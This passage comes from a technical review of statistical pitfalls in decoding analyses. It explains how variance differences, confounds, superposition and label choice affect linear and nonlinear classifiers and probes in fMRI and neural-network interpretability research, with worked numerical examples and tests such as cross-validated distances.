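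*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes matching of this kind for a model that processes DNA. Its linear probes average the activations over every nucleotide, or letter, in a stretch of DNA. The researchers matched positive examples to others whose coding sequences differed from theirs in length by no more than 20%. Even if every matched sequence were 20% shorter, and activations were independent from letter to letter, the ratio of the standard deviations would be only 1.12. The best linear rule could then reach 51.3% accuracy by using the difference in variance. However, some stretches also include DNA from either side of the coding sequence, so matching the lengths of the coding sequences does not fully equalise the number of letters averaged.

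Differences in text length can also create a mean difference. Suppose that the first token's activations differ from those of later tokens by the same vector **v** in every text. The first token contributes a third of the average for a 3-token text but only a twelfth for a 12-token text, so the class means differ by **v**/4. This difference would also appear in new data, although it has nothing to do with politeness. Random vectors would not reveal it, but running the probe on the tokens' positions would, because these average 2 in the short texts and 6.5 in the long ones. Averaging the first three tokens of every text would remove the difference, but picking three tokens at random from each long text would not, because the first token would be among them only a quarter of the time.

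## Tests that isolate a mean difference

Even with a balanced design, above-chance accuracy does not show that the class means differ. Testing for a mean difference requires a measure whose expected value depends only on the means. Several common alternatives to accuracy also fail this requirement.

### Cross-validated distance

Noise inflates the squared distance between the two estimated class means, which is the obvious measure of a mean difference. Suppose 100 voxels have the same mean response to classes A and B, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and each class has 20 trials. In each voxel, the estimated difference has a variance of 1/20 + 4/20 = 0.25. The squared distance across all 100 voxels therefore averages 25, although the true distance is zero.

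The cross-validated distance multiplies two independent estimates of the difference instead of squaring one. Let δ be the true difference between the class means in one voxel, and let two scanner runs give the estimates δ + e₁ and δ + e₂, where the errors average zero. Because the errors are independent, the expected product is

E[(δ + e₁)(δ + e₂)] = δ² + δ·E[e₁] + δ·E[e₂] + E[e₁]·E[e₂] = δ².

The variances of the errors do not appear in the result, so if the means are equal, the expected value is zero even when one class varies much more than the other. Summing over voxels gives an estimate of the squared distance between the mean patterns. With more than two runs, researchers multiply each run's difference by the average difference in the other runs, then average the products. The same calculation works for a neural network's activations if separate sets of inputs replace the runs.

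Individual estimates can be negative, and roughly half of them are when the true distance is zero. Replacing negative estimates with zero would bring back the upward bias.

Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, study the crossnobis distance, the version most common in brain imaging. It whitens the patterns first, so that noisy voxels and voxels with shared noise count for less. When two classes have different covariances, no single matrix can whiten both, but a poor matrix only makes the estimate less precise. It doesn't create a false distance, because when the means are equal, the test run's difference averages zero under any whitening matrix that is independent of that run's error.

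Nili and colleagues explain the zero expected value differently. If patterns scatter symmetrically around their class mean, every difference vector in the test run is as likely as its opposite, and the two products with the training vector cancel. This argument requires symmetric distributions, while the derivation above needs only independent errors that average zero.

This is confirmed by the skewed example, in which class A always gives 0 and class B gives −1 on 99% of trials and +99 on the rest. The product of two single-trial differences is 1 with probability 0.9801, −99 with probability 0.0198 and 9,801 with probability 0.0001, so its mean is exactly zero. But because the product is 1 about 98% of the time, a small experiment would usually suggest a mean difference, as would a direct comparison of the means.

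The precision of the estimate depends on the noise and the number of runs. For P voxels with independent noise and M runs, the formula of Diedrichsen and colleagues gives

variance of the estimate = 4·D²·v/M + 2·P·v²/(M(M − 1)),

where D² is the true squared distance summed over voxels and v is the variance of one run's estimated difference in one voxel. More variable patterns in one class raise v. This is why Hebart and Baker note that a variance difference leaves the average cross-validated distance unchanged but makes the estimates more variable.

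Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a test of whether the distance is above zero. In simulations without a true difference, Diedrichsen and colleagues found false-positive rates of 4.97% at the 5% level and 1.22% at the 1% level. They then applied the test to one person's left motor cortex, which mainly controls the right hand. The patterns differed significantly for all pairs of right-hand fingers and for 6 of the 10 pairs of left-hand fingers.

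A positive distance shows that the mean measurements differ, but not why. Head motion can shift the means, and a rectifying neuron can turn a variance difference in its input into a mean difference in its output. The runs also have to be independent. The trial-order effect in the counterbalanced design made them dependent and lowered the estimate below the true value.

### Designs with several conditions

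*Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA* (Allefeld and Haynes, 2014) extends the idea to designs with more than two conditions. Multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) compares the variance that an experimental effect explains with the variance left over. The cross-validated version calculates the explained part by multiplying effect estimates from the training runs by those from the test run, so the expected value of that part is zero when there is no effect. For two equally frequent conditions, the measure is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

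The extension is useful because pooling conditions can hide a mean difference. Suppose a person sees cats and dogs on the left and right of a screen. One voxel responds +1 to cats on the left and dogs on the right, and −1 to the other two combinations. Averaged over positions, cats and dogs both give 0, so the cross-validated distance between them is zero on average, even though their means differ by 2 at each position. MANOVA would detect this as an interaction, meaning the effect of the animal depends on its position.

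Pooling can also create a variance difference. If one class contains two kinds of picture with different mean patterns and the other contains only one, the first class's patterns will vary more. Allefeld and Haynes consider this the most likely cause of unequal covariances in fMRI, and they recommend modelling each kind of picture separately. They may overestimate the role of pooling, since head motion or unequal trial counts can have the same effect, but pooling is easy to check for.

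Measuring means directly does not necessarily reduce statistical power. Allefeld and Haynes simulated a fairly large mean difference in 123 voxels, with equal covariances, and compared tests with a 5% false-positive rate. The test that used cross-validated MANOVA detected the difference in 79% of datasets, compared with 55% and 53% for two tests that used accuracy. In real data on object categories from 12 people, however, accuracy gave the statistically stronger effects. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that variance differences can also increase accuracy.

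The method needs enough data to estimate the noise covariance. Allefeld and Haynes expect a typical fMRI study to have enough for groups of up to 257 neighbouring voxels. Larger regions require a simplified covariance estimate, such as one that partly ignores the correlations between voxels.

### Why the exemplar index responds to variance

The exemplar discriminability index of Nili and colleagues also compares patterns from independent parts of the data, but it is not zero when the means are equal. If the two stimuli have variances vA and vB and the same mean in many voxels, the expected index is

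√(vA + vB) − ½[√(2vA) + √(2vB)].

With variances of 0 and 1, this is 1 − √2/2, or about 0.29, as in the earlier example. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, it is 0.11. It is zero only when the variances are equal.

The square roots cause the problem. With squared distances, the expected index would be vA + vB − ½(2vA + 2vB) = 0. In fact, the index would then be identical to the cross-validated distance. If **a**₁ and **b**₁ are the patterns for the two stimuli in one half of the data, and **a**₂ and **b**₂ are those in the other half, then

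½(|**a**₁ − **b**₂|² + |**b**₁ − **a**₂|²) − ½(|**a**₁ − **a**₂|² + |**b**₁ − **b**₂|²) = (**a**₁ − **b**₁)·(**a**₂ − **b**₂).

Most of the studies that Nili and colleagues cite measured distance as one minus the correlation between two patterns, and this measure has the same weakness. Suppose the shared mean pattern has a variance of 1 across voxels, and the noise has a variance of 1 for A and 4 for B. The correlation is then 1/2 between two A patterns, 1/5 between two B patterns, and 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 between an A pattern and a B pattern. The index is the average correlation within stimuli minus the correlation between them. It equals 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03, even though the mean patterns are identical.

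Nili and colleagues report that the usual t-test of the index produces about 5% false positives. They checked this by simulating every stimulus with the same amount of noise and by shuffling the stimulus labels in their real data. Neither check covers stimuli that differ in variance. They also found that correcting for noise covariance made the tests almost three times as powerful on real data. Cross-validated distances benefit from the same correction, so researchers can get this power without the index's sensitivity to variance.

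### The ROC area

Unlike accuracy, the ROC area stays at 0.5 for any fixed weights when both classes are symmetric about the same point. If the scores are normally distributed and their means differ by d, it is

ROC area = Φ(d/√(sA² + sB²)).

The area under the ROC curve distinguishes the two explanations of 58.1% accuracy. It is 0.50 if the classes have the same mean but one has twice the standard deviation of the other, and 0.61 if their means differ by 0.41 standard deviations.

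The claim by Hebart and Baker that the area also reflects variance differences is true of a cruder version. An ROC curve plots the share of A correctly labelled A against the share of B wrongly labelled A as the threshold moves. Software given only the predicted labels has a single threshold to work with, so it draws straight lines from that one point to the corners of the plot. In the worked case, the shares are 91.3% and 75.2%, and the area under these lines is

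½(1 + 0.913 − 0.752) = 0.581,

which is just the balanced accuracy again. The area has to come from the scores. The full curve is above the diagonal on one side of its midpoint and below it on the other, and the two parts cancel.

Cross-validation trains a different classifier for each fold, so the scores pooled from different folds may have different centres. He et al. avoid this problem by calculating the area under the curve separately for each test set and averaging the results.

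The usual significance test for the area, the rank-sum test, assumes that the two classes have identical distributions when there is no effect. With 300 test patterns from a narrow class and 100 from a class with twice the standard deviation, the result would be significant at the 5% level about 10% of the time, even though the expected area is 0.5. With 200 patterns in each class, the rate would be about 6%. A standard error that allows for a different spread in each class avoids these extra false positives.

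Skewed classes are an exception. For example, the classes with the rare +99 have an area of 0.99 despite equal means. The area can also miss a difference in means. If A always gives 0 and B gives −1 or +3 equally often, the means differ by 1 but the area is 0.5. The area depends on which class usually scores higher, which matches the order of the means only when the distributions are reasonably symmetric.

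### Removing the mean difference and decoding again

Another approach is to make the class means equal and test whether a classifier still performs above chance. If it does, the remaining information should come from something other than a difference in means. The result depends heavily on which data the researcher uses to estimate the means.

Suppose a voxel gives one response to each of two classes, A and B, in each of four runs, and the researcher subtracts each class's four-run average from its responses. The adjusted responses might be −2, 0, −1 and 3 for A, and −3, 1, 2 and 0 for B. When run 3 is the test run, the other three runs average 1/3 for A and −2/3 for B, so a nearest-centroid classifier labels higher responses as A. But in run 3 the response is −1 for A and 2 for B, so the classifier gets both wrong. Over the four test runs, it gets 3 of the 8 responses right, or 37.5%.

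This happens because each class's adjusted responses sum to zero, so the training average is always the test response with its sign reversed, divided by 3. The difference between the training means therefore points the opposite way from the difference between the test patterns, and the classifier can classify at most one pattern in each test pair correctly. With hundreds of voxels, it would misclassify nearly all the test patterns. Removing the means this way would lower accuracy even if the original result had depended entirely on variance, so a fall from 60% to below 50% would not show that the original result depended on the means.

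The researcher should instead estimate the mean difference from training data only, and then subtract from every pattern its component along that direction, which doesn't require the test patterns' labels. The new classifier needs separate training data. The class means are exactly equal in the data used to fit the removal, so a logistic probe has an ROC area of 0.5 on those data whether or not the removal works on new data. He and colleagues use one part of the data to fit the removal, another to train new classifiers and a third to test them.

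Even then, some of the mean difference remains, because the estimated direction is never exactly right. He et al. show that when the original difference is large, the squared leftover difference depends on the number of dimensions divided by the number of patterns, not on the size of the original. For example, suppose 400 voxels have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean patterns are 3 apart, and the researcher estimates the difference from 1,600 patterns per class. Removing the estimated direction leaves the means about 0.7 apart. A nearest-centroid classifier trained on another 1,600 patterns per class would still be about 59% accurate, using only the leftover mean difference.

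Above-chance accuracy after removal is therefore ambiguous, and the researcher would have to measure the remaining distance to interpret it. Chance accuracy is also ambiguous, because the removed direction may have contained a variance difference as well. With only one voxel, removing the direction removes all the data.

### Shuffled labels and flipped signs

A permutation test shuffles the class labels, which is valid only if the labels are interchangeable, meaning that both classes have the same distribution. This is the test's null hypothesis, so a difference in variance alone makes it false. In the worked case, a permutation test of accuracy will be significant with enough data even though the means are equal. The result correctly shows that the classes differ, but not how they differ.

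Choosing the difference between the means as the test statistic doesn't fully solve this. If class A has variance vA and nA patterns, and class B has vB and nB, the estimated difference has a variance of vA/nA + vB/nB. Shuffling mixes the classes, and the variance across shuffles is approximately

vA/nB + vB/nA,

with the sample sizes swapped. When the sample sizes are equal, the two expressions agree and the test is approximately valid. With 300 patterns from a class with variance 1 and 100 from a class with variance 4, the true variance is 0.043 but shuffling suggests 0.023. The test would then find a mean difference about 15% of the time at the 5% level, when none exists. If the narrow class had the smaller sample instead, the rate would be below 1%, and the test would miss many real differences.

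Allefeld and Haynes use a permutation test that works even when the variances are unequal. They calculate the difference between the conditions in each run and flip its sign at random, for all voxels together. If both classes are symmetric about the same mean, each run's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the variances. With five runs, there are only 16 distinct combinations of signs, because flipping all five doesn't change the test statistic, so the smallest possible p-value for one person is 1/16. They therefore combined sign flips across 12 people.

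The sign-flip test can give false positives when the classes are skewed. In the earlier example with the rare +99, an experiment with eight runs and 12 trials per class in each run has a 38% chance of containing no +99. The difference between the classes is then the same in every run, so the real data have a larger cross-validated distance than any other combination of signs, and the p-value is 1/128. The test therefore reports a mean difference at the 1% level in at least 38% of experiments, although the means are equal.

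A significant group result shows that the means differ in some people, but not necessarily in most. Nili and colleagues discuss this limit for accuracy and the exemplar index, and it also applies to distances. A true squared distance can't be negative, so the group average is above zero if the distance is above zero in even one person.

### Decoding without a regional difference

Many fMRI studies compare decoding with a univariate analysis, which tests either each voxel separately or a region's average response. When decoding succeeds and the univariate analysis finds nothing, researchers often conclude that the region uses a multidimensional code. Davis, LaRocque and colleagues challenged this reasoning in *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?* (2014). According to Discover Magazine, they argued that decoding can exploit spatial differences that most neuroscientists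 would consider trivial in the response to a stimulus.

Suppose a single quantity, such as how alert a person is, raises the response of 50 voxels by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers that of 50 others by the same amount. This code has one dimension, since one number determines every voxel's change, and it leaves the region's average response unchanged. With 50 trials per condition, the expected z-score in each voxel is only 1, and on average fewer than one of the 100 voxels would be significant after correction for multiple tests. A nearest-centroid classifier trained on those trials would still be about 76% accurate on new ones, because it combines weak evidence from all the voxels.

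An effect can also differ in direction between people. If alertness raises a voxel's response in half of the participants and lowers it in the other half, the group average shows no effect, but a classifier trained separately for each person can succeed. Again, this result is not evidence about the number of dimensions.

"Mean" is ambiguous here because a region's mean response is an average over voxels, while a class mean is an average over trials in each voxel. In the alertness example, the regional means are equal but the class means differ. *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement* describes multivariate methods as detecting differences in the spatial arrangement of activity even when mean activation is the same. That is correct for regional means, but successful decoding could also come from variance.

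Removing the regional average before decoding is not a conclusive test either. Allefeld and Haynes found that the object-category effect became only slightly weaker when they removed the average, and much weaker when they kept only the average. They concluded that the effect was mostly not univariate. But Hebart and Baker caution that subtracting a regional average removes a shared response completely only if every voxel is equally sensitive to it. If a condition raises three voxels by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, subtracting the average of 1 leaves −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which a classifier can still use.

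Testing for several dimensions requires at least three conditions, as testing for a linear code does. Even if the conditions' mean patterns do not lie on a straight line, they may lie on a curve along which a single variable changes.

### From results to conclusions

The table assumes that the training and test data are independent, and that the ROC area comes from scores rather than predicted labels.

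| Accuracy | ROC area | Cross-validated distance | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above 0.5 | Above zero | The class means differ. A confound may still be the cause, and the code may be curved. |
| Above chance | Close to 0.5, with a narrow interval | Close to zero, with a narrow interval | The distributions differ, but a mean difference is too small to explain the accuracy. A variance difference is the first thing to check. |
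| Above chance | Above 0.5 | Close to zero, with a narrow interval | One class usually scores higher, although the means are about equal. Skewed or mixed classes are likely. |
| Above chance | Any value | Wide interval that includes zero | The data carry information about the variable. The source is undecided. |
| At chance | Any value | Above zero | The class means differ, but the classifier failed to use the difference, perhaps because of a badly placed threshold. |
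| Reliably below chance | Often below 0.5 | Often below zero | The training and test data are probably dependent, as after mean removal on all the data or in a counterbalanced design. |

The second row requires intervals because a non-significant p-value can result from too little data. An interval shows whether the data rule out a mean difference large enough to produce the observed accuracy.

Suppose a region has 400 voxels with independent noise, whose standard deviation is 1 in condition A and 2 in condition B. An experiment has ten runs with 20 trials per condition in each. A nearest-centroid classifier, tested on one run at a time, gets 84% of condition A and 31% of condition B right. Its balanced accuracy is 57.5%, three standard errors above chance, but its ROC area is 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.57. The cross-validated distance, summed over voxels, is 0.1. One run's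 estimated difference has a variance of (1² + 2²)/20 = 0.25 in each voxel, so the formula of Diedrichsen and colleagues gives a standard error of about 0.75 when the true distance is near zero. The 95% interval for the distance is therefore −1.4 to 1.6.

If a mean difference alone produced the 57.5% accuracy, with the same total noise divided equally between the conditions, the squared distance would be about 2.2 and the ROC area about 0.61. Both values are outside the intervals. The standard error grows with the true distance and would be 0.88 at a squared distance of 2.2, but the estimate would still be 2.4 standard errors too low. The researcher can therefore conclude that the conditions have different distributions and that a mean difference does not account for all of the accuracy. A smaller mean difference, with a squared distance of up to about 1.6, remains possible.

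The difference in spread is enough to explain the result. With 400 voxels and 180 training trials per condition, the earlier formula for the nearest-centroid classifier predicts exactly this accuracy from standard deviations of 1 and 2. The next step would be to find out why condition B varies more.

If the estimated distance had been 0.9 instead of 0.1, it would still not have been significant (z = 1.2). But the interval would have run from −0.6 to 2.4, so a mean difference could have explained all of the accuracy.

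## Comparing linear with nonlinear classifiers, and reading a linear failure

Researchers also compare classifiers to draw conclusions about a code, but accuracy depends on more than the code. It also depends on the amount of data, what the instrument measures and how the researcher labels the classes. If a nonlinear classifier does no better than a linear one, researchers can't safely conclude that the code is linear. Nor can they safely conclude from a linear classifier's failure that the code is nonlinear or that the information is absent.

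### When a nonlinear classifier does no better

*Comparison of multivariate classifiers and response normalizations for pattern-information fMRI* (Misaki et al., 2010) compared six classifiers on the same brain-imaging data. Each classifier decoded the category of visual objects from the early visual cortex and from the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. Each person was scanned for about an hour at 3 tesla, with voxels about 2 mm wide. Three of the classifiers were Fisher's linear discriminant, a linear SVM, and a pattern-correlation classifier, which compares each new pattern with the class averages. Two more flexible classifiers were k-nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar training patterns, and an SVM with radial basis functions, which can draw curved boundaries of almost any shape. The sixth was Gaussian naïve Bayes, which models each voxel separately.

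The linear discriminant and the linear SVM did best overall. The nonlinear classifiers never did better than the linear ones and sometimes did significantly worse, which Misaki and colleagues attribute to overfitting, or fitting the noise in the training trials. In support of this explanation, all the classifiers tended to improve when they used fewer, more responsive voxels, so even the linear ones probably had too many voxels for an hour of data.

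This is a good reason to use a linear classifier in an experiment of that size, but it is weak evidence that the code is linear. A flexible classifier has to estimate many more quantities, and with few trials the estimation errors can lower its accuracy more than the extra information it uses raises it.

Suppose that 100 voxels have a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and that the class means differ by 0.1 in each voxel, so the squared distance between the means is 1. Suppose also that the correlation between any two voxels differs between the classes by about 0.025, upwards for some pairs and downwards for others. The average product of the two voxels' responses then differs by the same amount. Over all 4,950 pairs, these differences add another 3 to the squared distance, so three-quarters of the separation is nonlinear. For a nearest-centroid classifier with p features and n training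 trials per class, accuracy is approximately

Φ( D² / (2√(D² + 2p/n)) ),

where D² is the squared distance between the class means of those features. A linear classifier has p = 100 and D² = 1. One that also uses the products has p = 5,050 and D² = 4.

| Training trials per class | Responses only | Responses and products |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| 100 | 61.4% | 57.7% |
| 1,000 | 67.6% | 70.3% |
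| 10,000 | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Unlimited | 69.1% | 84.1% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate at about 575 trials per class. An hour of scanning with one trial every eight seconds gives 225 per class. With that many, the linear classifier is about three percentage points more accurate, even though it can't use most of the separation between the classes.

Even with unlimited data, a tie between the linear and nonlinear classifiers would show only that no curved boundary separates these two classes better than the best flat one. It would not establish a linear code. In the earlier half-circle example, a linear classifier separates dim from bright lights perfectly, so a nonlinear classifier cannot do better.

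### The case for trying nonlinear classifiers

Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012), in *What Makes a Pattern?*, argued that brain-imaging researchers were missing information because they rarely tried nonlinear classifiers. In a literature search in August 2011, they found 115 fMRI studies that used pattern classification. Of these, 110 used linear classifiers, 16 used nonlinear ones, and 11 of those used both.

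To show what could be lost, they simulated a grid of 12 by 12 voxels over 240 time points, switching between states A and B every 10 time points. They placed the signal in a circle with a radius of three voxels and added noise and spatial smoothing. They ran a t-test on each voxel, and trained a linear SVM and a radial-basis SVM on each voxel with its four nearest neighbours.

In three of Kragel and colleagues' four datasets, the voxels' average responses differed between the states. In one, every voxel in the circle responded more in state B; in another, only a random quarter did, but four times as strongly; in the third, half the voxels changed in one direction and half in the other. Both classifiers detected all three signals, but the t-test missed most of the voxels in the third dataset. In the fourth dataset, which they call "interactive", two sets of voxels had opposite signs in state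 A and swapped signs over time, and neither set was active in state B. Only the nonlinear classifier detected this signal.

Kragel and colleagues describe the information in the fourth dataset as lying exclusively in the interaction between voxels. But they also describe each voxel in the circle as either above or below zero in state A and at zero in state B, apart from noise, so its squared response alone is enough to distinguish the states. This is another case of equal means and unequal variances. Without noise, a threshold on one voxel could classify all of state B and half of state A correctly, for 75% accuracy. So a successful linear rule existed, but the linear SVM did not find it. That is unsurprising with five voxels and about 200 training time points, because the boundary then tends to fall close to the shared mean.

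The simulations are consistent with the results of Misaki and colleagues, because a flexible classifier has little opportunity to overfit when the signal is clear and it uses only five voxels at a time. Kragel and colleagues therefore recommend comparing linear and nonlinear classifiers on small, local groups of voxels. They also warn that nonlinear classifiers can use ordinary differences in mean activity, so a nonlinear classifier's success alone does not show that a code is nonlinear.

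### Information that the measurement averages away

A linear classifier can fail because the measurements have lost information that the neurons carry. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, tested this in macaques, whose brains contain several small patches of cortex specialised for faces. The science blogger Neuroskeptic describes the design in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* The monkeys saw pictures of five men, each from five viewpoints. Four had electrodes that recorded single neurons and five had fMRI scans, with one monkey in both groups.

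Dubois and colleagues could decode viewpoint from fMRI in every face patch, but they could not decode the man's identity, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. In patch AL, neurons encoded both variables, but fMRI decoding recovered only viewpoint. They concluded that identity could not be decoded because neurons with similar identity preferences are too weakly clustered for fMRI to detect.

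Clustering can greatly increase the signal in a voxel's average, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose a voxel contains 40,000 neurons, and each responds one unit more strongly to one of two men, chosen at random for each neuron. Most of these preferences cancel in the average, leaving a typical difference of 1/√40,000, or 0.005 units. If the neurons instead form 100 clusters of 400, with one randomly chosen preference per cluster, the typical difference is 1/√100, or 0.1 units, 20 times as large. A decoder with access to the individual neurons could do equally well in both cases. A nonlinear classifier would not recover signal lost in the voxel average.

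*What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* argues, from proofs and simulations, that fMRI can recover similarities between representations only if the neural code is smooth at the scale of voxels, so that similar stimuli produce similar activity there. The variables that researchers have decoded from fMRI are therefore likely to be a biased sample of those the brain represents. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* does report decoding face identity from human fMRI, but it used only two identities, so any consistent difference between the two faces would be enough for decoding to succeed.

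### The wrong labels

In the Othello network, the measurements were complete and the labels were the problem. Linear probes read a stone's colour poorly, but they were 99% accurate at telling "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) from "yours", although both labellings describe the same board. A stone is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. If m is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, the stone's colour is

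m·t,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations encode m along one direction and t along another, and all four combinations are equally common, this is the XOR problem again. Within the plane of those two directions, no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy, whereas a nonlinear probe can recover the colour.

A researcher who had only the colour labels would therefore see a nonlinear probe beat a linear one, even with unlimited data. Yet the network encodes the ownership of each stone linearly, and only the conversion from ownership to colour is nonlinear. Lee and colleagues take the example to show that whether a representation counts as linear depends crucially on the choice of feature. A failed linear probe is evidence against a linear code for the labels the researcher used, but the network may still linearly encode another description of the same inputs.

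### More features than dimensions

A linear probe can also fail when the labels are right and the code is exactly linear. This can happen under superposition, when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers each feature's value to within a small error.

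A single unit is enough to show the difference. Let its activation be

y = z₁ + 2z₂ + 4z₃,

where each feature z is 0 or 1. The eight combinations give the eight numbers from 0 to 7, so y determines all three features. But z₁ is on for the odd numbers and off for the even ones, and no threshold on y can separate those with a balanced accuracy above 62.5%. The average of y is still 4 when z₁ is on and 3 when it is off. A test of the class means could therefore detect the shift, even though the probe's accuracy is poor.

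The failure may appear only on new combinations of features. If z₂ and z₃ are always off in the training data, a probe can learn the threshold ½ and classify z₁ perfectly. When z₂ or z₃ is on, y is at least 2, so the probe always classifies z₁ as on and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the features, and non-linear if recovering them takes a nonlinear decoder.

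Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and only some of the features are active for any one input. If **a**ⱼ is the direction of feature j and **b**ᵢ contains the probe's weights for feature i, the probe's output is

zᵢ(**b**ᵢ·**a**ᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(**b**ᵢ·**a**ⱼ), summed over all other features j.

The sum is interference from the other active features. To keep it below ε for every combination of k active features, each overlap **b**ᵢ·**a**ⱼ must be at most about ε/k, because the overlaps might all have the same sign. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better, and that the same limit holds for classifiers with a threshold. With nonlinear decoding, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for m features.

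*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that decoding a million features, with 100 active at once, requires about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear decoder and 20,000 with a linear one. The paper notes that a typical language model's layer has 4,096. These estimates were calculated with the unknown constants in the formulas set to 1, so they illustrate how quickly the two requirements grow but cannot show whether a particular layer is wide enough.

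The quadratic cost is also a worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random feature directions and a combination of active features that does not depend on them. The overlaps then have random signs and largely cancel, so the interference grows as √k. Without measurement noise, all errors stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

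d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

A layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for 26 active features out of a million, with an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%. For 100 active features, the formula gives a width of about 15,300 dimensions. The formula is a sufficient condition, so a narrower layer may also work.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on simulated activations that were exactly linear in their features. The task was to decide whether one feature's value was above 0.5, and the test data contained combinations of active features that were missing from the training data. With up to 500 features, the linear probe was 83% accurate on the new combinations. Sparse coding, a nonlinear method that reproduces each activation from a small set of features, reached 92% when it learned the feature directions from the data and about 97% when it was given the true directions.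 With many more features, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions well and was less accurate than the linear probe.

In real language models, sparse coding was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes on average across eight text-classification tasks (95.8% vs. 95.6% for Gemma-2-2B, and 92.4% vs. 92.2% for the smaller Pythia-70M). None of these tasks used new combinations of features, so they did not test the situation in which the probe had failed. Superposition may therefore explain why a probe fails on a real model, but these experiments do not show how often it does.

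### How to make the comparison informative

A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, helps to show whether a tie between linear and nonlinear classifiers reflects a linear code or a shortage of data. In the table of simulated voxels, the linear classifier's accuracy has nearly levelled off at 1,000 trials per class, while the nonlinear classifier's is still rising steeply. A researcher who sees this pattern should not draw conclusions from a tie. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a similar pattern when they encoded 100 features, 10 of them active at a time, in 47 dimensions. As they increased the training set to 1,000 examples, the average correlation between the true features and those recovered by sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to 0.98.

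The comparison also needs a confidence interval. Suppose two classifiers label the same 400 test trials, are equally accurate and disagree on 80. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √80/400, or 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −4.4 to +4.4. The nonlinear classifier could still have a real advantage of four points. The test trials should come from different scanner runs than the training trials, because a flexible classifier may learn noise shared by trials in the same run. Misaki and colleagues got higher accuracies when they left out pairs of stimuli than when they left out whole runs, which suggests that generalising to a new run is harder.

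A nonlinear classifier is more informative if it is designed to detect a particular kind of structure, as a quadratic classifier is for differences in variance and covariance. With 100 voxels, the squares and products add 5,050 features, but the researcher can first reduce the patterns to their 10 principal components, the directions in which the training patterns vary most. The quadratic classifier then has 65 features, made up of the 10 components and their 55 squares and products. A linear classifier on the first 65 principal components has the same number of weights, so comparing the two partly controls for capacity, the ability to fit arbitrary data.

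If the hypothesis is only that one class varies more, the squared distance of each pattern from the overall training mean may be the only feature the classifier needs. A classifier this sensitive to variance will also detect variance differences that come from unequal trial counts or head motion, so the checks on random numbers and control measurements are even more important for a quadratic classifier than for a linear one.

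When the quadratic classifier does not perform above chance, the researcher can test its sensitivity, for example by shuffling the class labels of the real patterns, multiplying one group's deviations from the mean by 1.2, and running the same analysis. If the classifier usually misses this artificial 20% difference in standard deviation, its failure on the real labels does not rule out a difference of that size.

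Flexible probes raise the opposite worry, that they succeed by learning the task themselves. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this in language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Probes with a hidden layer learned many of the random labels, more than linear probes did.

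The same control helps to interpret a nonlinear probe's advantage. If the nonlinear probe beats a linear one by 5 points on the real labels and by 20 points on random labels, memorisation could easily explain the 5 points. In a brain-imaging experiment, the researcher could create the random labels by assigning each picture to one of two groups at random and keeping it in that group whenever it appears.

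A linear probe can also succeed because a network has many units, regardless of what it has learned. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two variables through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network with random weights. Linear regression recovered both variables almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. Probing an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful baseline for both linear and nonlinear probes.

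If a linear probe fails, the researcher can look for better labels by splitting the data on a second variable. For example, suppose a probe for black and white stones is trained only on positions where Black moves next. It would in effect learn "mine" and "yours", so it should be about 99% accurate on other positions where Black moves next, and wrong about 99% of the time where White does. Accuracy that far below chance indicates that the second variable reverses the label along the same direction, which suggests relabelling the stones as "mine" and "yours". Accuracy near 50% would suggest instead that the two kinds of position use unrelated directions.

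A researcher who tries enough labellings will find one that appears linear by chance. At the 5% significance level, about one in 20 uninformative labellings will pass the test, so the researcher should choose a labelling on one part of the data and test it on another.

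## Checking a linear probe of a neural network

Probing an artificial network avoids some of the problems of brain imaging. Most networks compute the same activations whenever they receive the same input, so there is almost no measurement noise. A dataset can also contain 100,000 inputs instead of a few hundred trials.

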